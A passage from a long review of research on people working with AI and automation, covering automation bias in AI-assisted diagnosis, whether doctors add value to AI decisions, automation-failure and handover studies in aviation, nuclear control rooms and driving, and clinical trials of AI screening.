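Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call participants biased only if the participants had enough information to work out the best answer. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

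The main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how often flights are late. Suppose it flags 80% of late flights and 20% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a warning is right 80% of the time. If one flight in ten is late, a warning is right only 31% of the time, and a participant who loses the same amount for either mistake should book anyway. The AI also gives a confidence score, but participants cannot tell whether the score depends on which answer the AI gave. Researchers who found that participants followed many wrong warnings would be tempted to report over-reliance, even though participants had no way to know whether they should follow the warnings.

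This weakens the usual explanations of why pairs do badly more than it weakens the finding that they do. A pair that scores 69% when the AI alone would score 73% does four percentage points worse, whether the people reasoned badly or lacked a number they needed. But the remedy may be as simple as telling them that number. Doctors are probably often in the same position as the people booking flights, because few can know how often their software is wrong about a particular kind of patient.

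### How radiologists weigh an AI's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated how doctors misuse advice. The study recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output, and had to pass a short test on the instructions.

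The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, moving their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when they confidently ruled out a disease, or when the radiologist was unsure. Accuracy fell when the predictions were uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that the patient was healthy. These effects roughly cancelled out.

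Extra information cannot harm a perfect reasoner on average, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated what the radiologists were doing wrong. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where ideal reasoning would give both a weight of 1. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

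The two errors can shift an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. If that evidence is entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 69%. If the AI has only detected a shadow she had already noticed, she should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at 34%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Telling her to trust the AI more would therefore improve her estimates for some patients and worsen them for others.

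The accuracy figures have a weakness common in this field. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. If the AI detected something that all five had missed, that would count as an error. Agarwal and colleagues report similar results with several other ways of setting the standard.

They then calculated who should read each X-ray. The best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist with the AI. When a missed diagnosis was costly enough, radiologists took part in about half the cases, mainly those where the AI's prediction was uncertain. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* describes a similar result for acute respiratory distress syndrome,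 a severe form of lung failure. Having an AI read each X-ray first and pass uncertain cases to physicians worked better than using either alone. The gain in both studies came from dividing cases between the AI and physicians, and did not depend on physicians weighing the AI's opinion against their own.

### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it into serious errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists graded this share of mammograms correctly:

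| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate the harm. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those 12 they would have graded correctly alone. A run of ten correct suggestions also gave them a reason to trust the system.

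Wrong advice can do damage by changing where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancer. A doctor who hasn't looked at a tumour has no opinion of her own to compare with the AI's, so asking her to weigh the two more carefully would not help.

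Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If clinicians responded to both models in practice as they did in the study, AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was biased for fewer than about one patient in five.

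Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With these, the ordinary model raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased one lowered it by 9.1. The biased model had lowered accuracy by about two points more without explanations, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The explanations sometimes revealed the bias, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For patients over 80, for example, they showed that the model was influenced by low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the clinicians' accuracy did not recover. This weakens the case for rules that rely on explanations to make human oversight effective.

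People trained to evaluate AI output critically still seem to be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

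The gap is an average over all six vignettes, so it was probably about twice as large on the three with errors. The physicians who received wrong recommendations also missed the help that the others got from correct ones. Because the experiment had no group without AI, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the harm of wrong recommendations and how much from the lost benefit of correct ones.

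The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained physicians six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

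The researchers call these additions a nudge, but the light also carried new information, because it was based on the average rating of three other language models. Other models can probably detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the benefit could be much smaller in ordinary use.

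Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that the studies of harm are too few and too limited in design to show how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair about the size of the effect. But it is fairly well established that wrong advice misleads doctors, since this happened in studies with different designs and several kinds of AI, including Jabbour's trial, which had a baseline without AI.

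### Who gives an opinion first

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a trial in late 2023, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some researchers blame this gap between GPT-4 and the physicians using it on the way doctors and AI exchange opinions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The clinician could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

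The trial randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians with ordinary resources, such as reference websites, scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who used it. The difference between the two orders could also have been due to chance, though the trial was too small to detect one smaller than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

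The gain from seeing the AI second is harder to interpret than the gain from seeing it first, because the 75% baseline came from the same clinicians' answers before they saw the AI. Some of their improvement may reflect a second look at the case. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first opinion to pull later ones towards it, and Everett and colleagues found signs that it affected the AI too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the clinician went first, but in only 3% of those where the AI did. An AI that copies the clinician's diagnoses will miss the same things the clinician missed. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's notes, and hiding the result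 until the doctor has committed to an answer, though the trial did not test that arrangement.

A larger body of evidence suggests that how people and AI work together matters, though it does not settle which arrangement is best. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but a clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI finished and handed the case to the other.

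### Whether to remove the person

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that hospitals might soon do better to let AI work alone in parts of medicine where it outperforms doctors. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030, and think doctors who oversee it are likely to make its results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay.

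They rely on the meta-analyses by Vaccaro's and Liu's groups and on direct comparisons between doctors and AI. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 16% of a subset of those cases. They also give two reasons why doctors may be unable to help. Roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate, and experts distrust it most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they would need to correct it.

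Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, adds an economic reason in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. He points out that careful checking becomes harder to motivate as AI improves. Suppose each check takes three minutes. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, a checker who catches every error finds one every half hour on average. If it is wrong in one out of a hundred, she finds one every five hours, and her employer would struggle to pay her enough to stay careful.

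The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them. Emanuel's group also concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, that AI models can still behave unpredictably, and that a few recent studies found that doctors alone did at least as well. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

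Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis that the essay cites, draws a different conclusion from it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, he argues against giving up on collaboration and says organisations should redesign the whole process so that people and AI each do what they do better. The data partly support him. Nearly all the experiments tested a person who received advice and then made the final decision, so they count against that arrangement but provide little evidence about others. But the few experiments that divided the task in advance are too imprecise to show that his alternative works.

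Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, suggests a middle course of automating the cases where the AI is confident and sending the harder ones to people. This seems to fit the present evidence best, because it removes doctors from decisions where they would mostly introduce errors and keeps them for those where the AI is weakest. But it depends on the AI's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy, which is less likely for patients unlike those in the experiments.

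Nearly all these studies measure average accuracy, so a hospital would also need to check whether the doctor catches the most harmful errors, as in the dosing example, before removing her.

### Stakes, workload and long use

Participants in these experiments could not hurt a patient, so they might have taken less care than usual. Agarwal's team checked for this by comparing their radiologists with those who had originally read the same X-rays in hospital, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. This suggests that the participants made a normal effort, but the original radiologists were not using AI. A doctor who might be sued could check the AI's advice more carefully than the participants did, or could follow it more often because disagreeing with it would look bad in court. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

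Laboratory conditions are also unusually calm. Everett's clinicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, with nobody interrupting them and all the relevant facts already on the page. A doctor on a busy ward has to collect those facts and may see dozens of alerts in a shift. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as they receive more of them.

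The experiments on wrong advice also used far higher error rates than any hospital would tolerate, from 30% of suggestions in Dratsch's main set to half in the trials in Pakistan. Researchers use high rates because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough mistakes. Rarer errors would mislead fewer doctors in total, but each might be more likely to go unnoticed, since a doctor who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to doubt the next.

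Most of the studies also examine only the diagnosis. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that controlled studies have shown bad advice can worsen decisions but have not shown how often this injures patients. In a 2026 review they cite, 1,048 of 4,609 clinical studies of language models used data from real patients, and only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials.

Most participants used the AI for a few hours at most, so these results may not predict how well a doctor would do after two years with the same software. She could learn which of its suggestions to trust and do better than the participants did, but she could also lose the skill to notice its mistakes and do worse.

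## Experiments where conditions change or the automation fails

Researchers were studying automation failures long before hospitals had AI advisers, mostly with software that helps people run aircraft or industrial plants. Participants typically work with reliable software for a while before it stops or makes a mistake, and researchers measure how well they cope. These experiments test Bainbridge's argument that people who have been watching a machine are poorly prepared to take over from it.

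### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Many researchers expect more automation to improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Some of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when software takes on more of four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or does more of any one of them.

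The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A correlation of +1 would mean the outcome rose with every step up in automation in every experiment.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after a failure | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 12 |

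The workload result could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. They show how consistently people did better or worse, but not by how much, because many of the original papers did not report effect sizes.

The trade-off was sharpest where software went from analysing information to selecting the action. In a hospital, a display that shows where a patient's blood sugar is heading would only analyse information, while an adviser that proposes a dose would select the action. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of design, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. A plausible reason for the trade-off is that people who have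 to choose an action keep track of the situation in order to choose well.

Whether extra automation is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose a hospital can choose between two dosing systems. With the more automated one, staff and software together make two errors per 1,000 doses when the software works, but get 60% of doses wrong when it fails. With the less automated one, they make five errors per 1,000 doses when the software works and get 20% wrong when it fails. If the software fails on one dose in 1,000, the more automated system leads to about 2.6 errors per 1,000 doses and the less automated one to 5.2. If it fails on 20 in 1,000, the figures are about 14 and 9. The less automated system is better once the software fails on more than about seven doses in 1,000. A hospital that chooses the better system based on last year's failure rate could therefore end up with the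 worse one if a change in its patients changes that rate.

### Licensed operators in nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to experts doing complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. The other eight experiments behind the failure result used students, who had usually trained for a few hours at most.

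*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The amount of help they got from software ranged from none to a great deal. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, contrary to the prediction that it would decline. Automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they handled failures.

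*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that two other simulator studies had similar results. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in if something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and gave 17 probable cases to experts for closer study, but concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In the other, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not worsen the response to failures. This second study is weaker evidence about real crews because the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they were free to ignore the software.

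Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed crews did not test their claim. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software breaks down or gives bad advice, but in this experiment a valve failed to close while the procedure software kept working. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not know the valve's position. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect on failures. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

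The objection about the valve seems right, and it weakens both sides' arguments. The nuclear experiment suggests that automation need not make experts worse at handling plant problems while the automation itself keeps working. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports a similar result from a simulated railway-signalling task, in which workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. The student experiments suggest that people do worse when the automation fails. Neither set of experiments has shown how experts cope with failing automation, which is what a hospital or an airline most needs to know. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work.

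The gap is even wider for general-purpose AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* argues that generative AI can take over all four functions at once, and that nobody has tested whether the older findings, which it says come only from trained operators, apply to people who use generative AI. But most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students, so the older experiments may be a better guide to ordinary users than the paper suggests, though they used much simpler software.

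### Doctors and a failing heart-sound adviser

A recent medical experiment comes closer to the missing test, because its participants were physicians and its software failed. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and finally to 0%. The study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, and Neely (2026) summarises it in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

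The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly.

At the start, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. By the end, every suggestion was wrong, so they must have rejected most of them to score 58%. They were evidently not following the AI blindly, but most did not conclude from their many disagreements with it that it had broken. Some of the drop in their scores may have occurred because, in the final block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. The failure was also far more abrupt than most real ones, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

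One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which is often proposed as a remedy for automation bias. In the final block they scored 52%, while the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The experiment was small, so the gap might be due to chance, but the result gives hospitals no reason to rely on this remedy.

Recording a doctor's first opinion could still help the hospital detect the failure. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she will disagree with it in 26% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 60%, she will disagree in 44%. Over 50 cases, she would disagree about 22 times instead of 13, a rise that would seldom happen by chance. One doctor might take weeks to see 50 such cases and would probably not be counting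 her disagreements, but a hospital that pooled the records of ten doctors could notice the rise within days.

Such an alarm would have to use opinions that doctors gave before seeing the AI's answer, because a doctor who has seen it may agree with a mistake. It would also be ambiguous, because disagreements increase when either the doctor or the AI gets worse. Byun and Wilder found no reliable warning of this kind when human and AI forecasters moved to new topics.

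Neely proposes testing reviewers more directly by planting known errors among the AI's suggestions and counting how many they catch. Airports have long done something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch. In a hospital, someone would have to stop a planted error before it reached a patient. The test also covers only the kinds of error its designers think to plant. A hospital would still learn far more from it than from requiring a doctor to sign off on every case.

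### Updates that make the AI better and the pair worse

An update that improves an AI can also confuse its users. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied people who learn from experience when to trust an AI. If an update changes which cases the AI gets wrong, what these people have learned goes out of date.

Suppose an insulin adviser gets 100 of every 1,000 doses wrong, all for patients on steroids. The doctors have noticed this, so they check every steroid patient's dose carefully and correct 90 of the errors, leaving 10. An update then reduces the adviser's errors to 60, with 20 for steroid patients and 40 for patients with kidney disease, whom the old version handled well. The doctors still check the steroid patients' doses and correct 18 of those 20 errors, but they accept the other 40. The update has raised the adviser's accuracy from 90% to 94%,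 but it has also increased the number of errors that reach patients from 10 to 42.

Bansal and colleagues found this effect in a simple game where participants decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on whether objects were defective. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern that people could learn. An update made the AI more accurate but introduced new kinds of mistakes, and it lowered participants' scores.

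They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the insulin example, the old adviser was right on 900 doses and the new one is right on 860 of those, so the compatibility is about 96%. The harm comes from the other 40 doses, which the new adviser gets wrong. When they retrained ordinary models on more data for three real tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, the new versions made errors that the old ones had not. Developers can reduce these new errors by penalizing each one during training, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

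The effect depends on users already knowing where the AI tends to err. Doctors who rarely learn how their patients fared have little such knowledge to lose, so a more accurate model is probably better for them. The effect also fades as people learn the new pattern of errors, so a hospital with good feedback might do worse for a month and then better than before. The danger is greatest for a hospital whose software runs on another company's model, because that model may change without anyone telling the doctors.

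### Machines as teammates

In most of these experiments, one person works with one machine. Many failures in practice involve several of each, and Cooke argues in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* that researchers should study how the whole group responds.

Nancy Cooke studied crews of three who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. One member was the pilot, one navigated and one ran the camera. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of pilot: a computer program based on a theory of human thinking, a human novice, and an experimenter expert at coordinating crews. Crews with the expert did best. Crews with the program did about as well overall as crews with the novice, but they dealt with each target less efficiently.

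The program's weakness was mainly in communication. In other analyses of these crews, the researchers found that crews with the program exchanged less information, and that crews did better when members volunteered information before anyone asked. Crews with the program also coordinated most rigidly, while crews with the expert were flexible without being chaotic. Rigid coordination is fine for a routine mission, but when a crew meets an unexpected obstacle, someone needs to mention it without being asked. The program predates large language models, which are much better at conversation, so developers may have largely fixed this weakness since then.

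People may also behave differently because they think a teammate is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one kind of movement and had only a partial view. Ten teams consisted of three ordinary participants. In 12 others, the third member was "Alice", a human expert whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

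The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings than the all-human teams. The two did about equally well when the rings were large, but the teams with Alice did significantly worse when the rings were medium-sized or small. Her teammates talked less and made more control movements than people in the all-human teams, even though Alice herself made no more movements than a human in her position. The gap was not significant in the first session but was in the second and third, even as the participants' opinion of Alice improved.

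Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that an AI teammate disrupts a team, but the experiment changed more than the AI label. Alice was an expert trained to behave the same way on every trial, while the third member of an all-human team was a beginner who could adapt freely. Her skill should have helped, so presumably either the label or her fixed behavior did harm, and the experiment cannot show which. The researchers also ran the all-human teams in one phase and the teams with Alice in another. A cleaner test would use the same expert in both conditions and tell only half the teams that she was an AI.

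If people work badly with a machine because they misunderstand it, explaining it to them might help. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people played a surveillance game in which they flew one aircraft and an AI flew another. The team earned points for identifying targets, which was safe, and for identifying the targets' weapons, which required flying within their range. The AI's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to send it to identify the weapons. Some participants read a six-page description of the AI beforehand, some practised with it for a round, and the rest did neither.

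Those who read the description adopted sophisticated strategies fastest, but they played too cautiously to get high scores. Those who practised took more risks and tried more ways of controlling the AI, though they felt less sure how it worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a description with practice. Excessive caution is a smaller fault in a hospital than in a game that rewards risk, so a written description may be more useful in a hospital than it was in the game. But this AI followed fixed rules that fitted into six pages, and nobody could describe a large language model so completely.

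A shorter explanation may be enough if it describes a specific weakness of the AI. In *Explaining AI Weaknesses Improves Human-AI Performance in a Dynamic Control Task* (2025), Rieger and colleagues told some participants about one weakness of the AI that was helping them control a changing process. Those participants did better than others who had the same help without the warning. This suggests that telling doctors which patients a new version handles worse could be a simple, partial remedy for the problem with updates. It can help only with weaknesses the developer knows about.

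### The Air Force experiments

In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has been testing AI with its own specialists on battle management, which includes deciding which aircraft and weapons should deal with which threats. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. It used a complex scenario of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover. The best of several AI tools produced plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals did.

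This result is a counterexample to the idea that people always handle unfamiliar situations better than machines. But a scenario that is new to the officers may not be new to the software, because its developers knew what sort of problem they were building it for. The study also compared software with people, so it provides little evidence about whether officers working with the software would do better than the software alone.

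In the previous experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, roughly 90 of the 300 or so solutions to each problem would be invalid, and an officer who needed ten seconds to check each solution would take 50 minutes to check them all. In practice, officers would look at a few and trust the software's ranking, so their contribution would depend on how well the software chose which options to show them.

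*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a later battle-management experiment. Faster decisions are valuable in air combat, but officers could also decide quickly by approving every plan. A stronger test would plant faults in the software's plans and measure how many the officers catch.

### Adaptive automation

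If a high degree of automation is best for routine work and a lower one is best in a failure, a system might do well to switch between them. In adaptive automation, the division of work shifts with conditions. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. Sensors track signs such as a pilot's heart rate, pupil size and gaze, along with the demands of the task, and software uses these to estimate how busy the pilot is. The automation takes over a task when the estimate gets too high and hands it back when the estimate gets too low, before the pilot gets bored.

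Designers have to decide what triggers a switch. The trigger can be the person's state, an event such as an engine fault, or a fall in the person's performance. They must also decide who has the final say. The software can switch by itself, the person can choose when to switch, or the software can propose a switch and wait for consent.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared shifting work between people and automation with fixed automation or manual control. When work shifted, performance was better by 0.35 standard deviations (Hedges' g), safety measures by 0.30, and workload by 0.50. Shifts helped most when they were triggered by the person's state and least when they were triggered by poor performance. People can experience a shift triggered by poor performance as a reprimand, and Johnson cites experiments in which such shifts increased fatigue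 and anxiety.

These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which is unlikely for separate sets of results, so they are probably approximations. "Safety" here mostly means awareness and responses to simulated faults, because laboratory studies rarely have accidents to count. The comparison also mixes fixed automation with manual control, so it cannot show that switching is better than automating the task, and many designers have to choose between those two.

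Johnson also argues that returning the task to the person at intervals helps them notice critical changes and recover when automation fails. Bainbridge similarly suggested a period of manual control in each shift. There is almost no evidence on whether returning the task preserves skill, since only two of the 35 studies tested people unaided afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

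Vogl and colleagues studied consent to automation with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four small tasks at once on a computer, and software that estimated their workload could take over part of the job. The software took over without their consent in some sessions and only with their agreement in others. The researchers also varied whether the display showed what the automation was doing and why.

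Voluntary handoffs were clearly better than forced ones. They helped the aviators keep understanding the situation as control changed hands, the largest effect in the study's summary, and rely on the automation more appropriately. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the explanatory display increased the aviators' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. The best combination was voluntary handoffs without the display, and the worst was forced handoffs with it.

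This conflicts with Johnson's review, which recommends always showing what the automation is doing and preferably why. The most likely explanation is that reading takes attention, and a person with four tasks has none to spare. Vogl and colleagues propose hiding the information by default and showing it on demand or at quieter moments. One laboratory task may not be enough evidence for that. An explanation is most useful when the automation is about to do the wrong thing, so a display that takes a little effort to read every day might still be worth having for when the automation fails.

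Requiring consent also has a limit, because the pilot who most needs help may be unconscious or too busy to answer. A system that waits for approval, like the insulin adviser at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, then does nothing. It therefore makes sense for a system to ask before taking over a radio task but to act without asking when a jet is seconds from the ground.

### What a handover costs

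Every shift in adaptive automation is a handover, and people need time to recover from one. The best measurements of this come from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take back control on a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h) when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. A car at that speed covers roughly 800 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers doing another task generally took longer.

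The range of response times is more useful to a designer than the average. If a typical driver takes five seconds, a car that gives seven seconds' warning will look safe in most trials but still leave the slowest drivers without enough time to respond. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, compared warnings of five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but drove worse.

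Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. If an adaptive system returned control for two minutes at a time, a driver who needed 40 seconds to recover would drive below their normal standard for a third of each spell. When a system switches often, the harm from handovers can therefore outweigh the benefit of matching the work to the person. Designers can reduce switching by setting separate thresholds for taking a task and giving it back, so that small changes in workload do not trigger repeated handovers.

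Simulator studies probably overestimate how attentive drivers would be on the road. Participants knew that researchers were watching and expected something to happen within the hour, whereas someone who has commuted in a self-driving car for a year without incident may be asleep. But participants also had little practice at taking over, and regular drivers might improve with practice.

Longer warnings would help, but a system can give them only when it can predict that it will need a person. A car can announce a motorway exit minutes ahead, but not a sensor failure or a child in the road. Simulator experiments also usually test one handover at a time, and a supervisor who manages one well may not have time for ten at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis needed help from remote staff at the same time.

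## Trials and before-and-after studies in clinics

Studies in working clinics are harder to run than experiments on written cases or old scans, and many don't measure whether patients got better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favorable results, mostly on short-term measures such as accuracy or reading time. Only four of the 26 studies on choosing treatments measured how patients fared. A few larger studies went further, testing arrangements that ranged from a device doctors could choose not to use to software that makes a diagnosis on its own.

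### Sorting mammograms

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which ones need both. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

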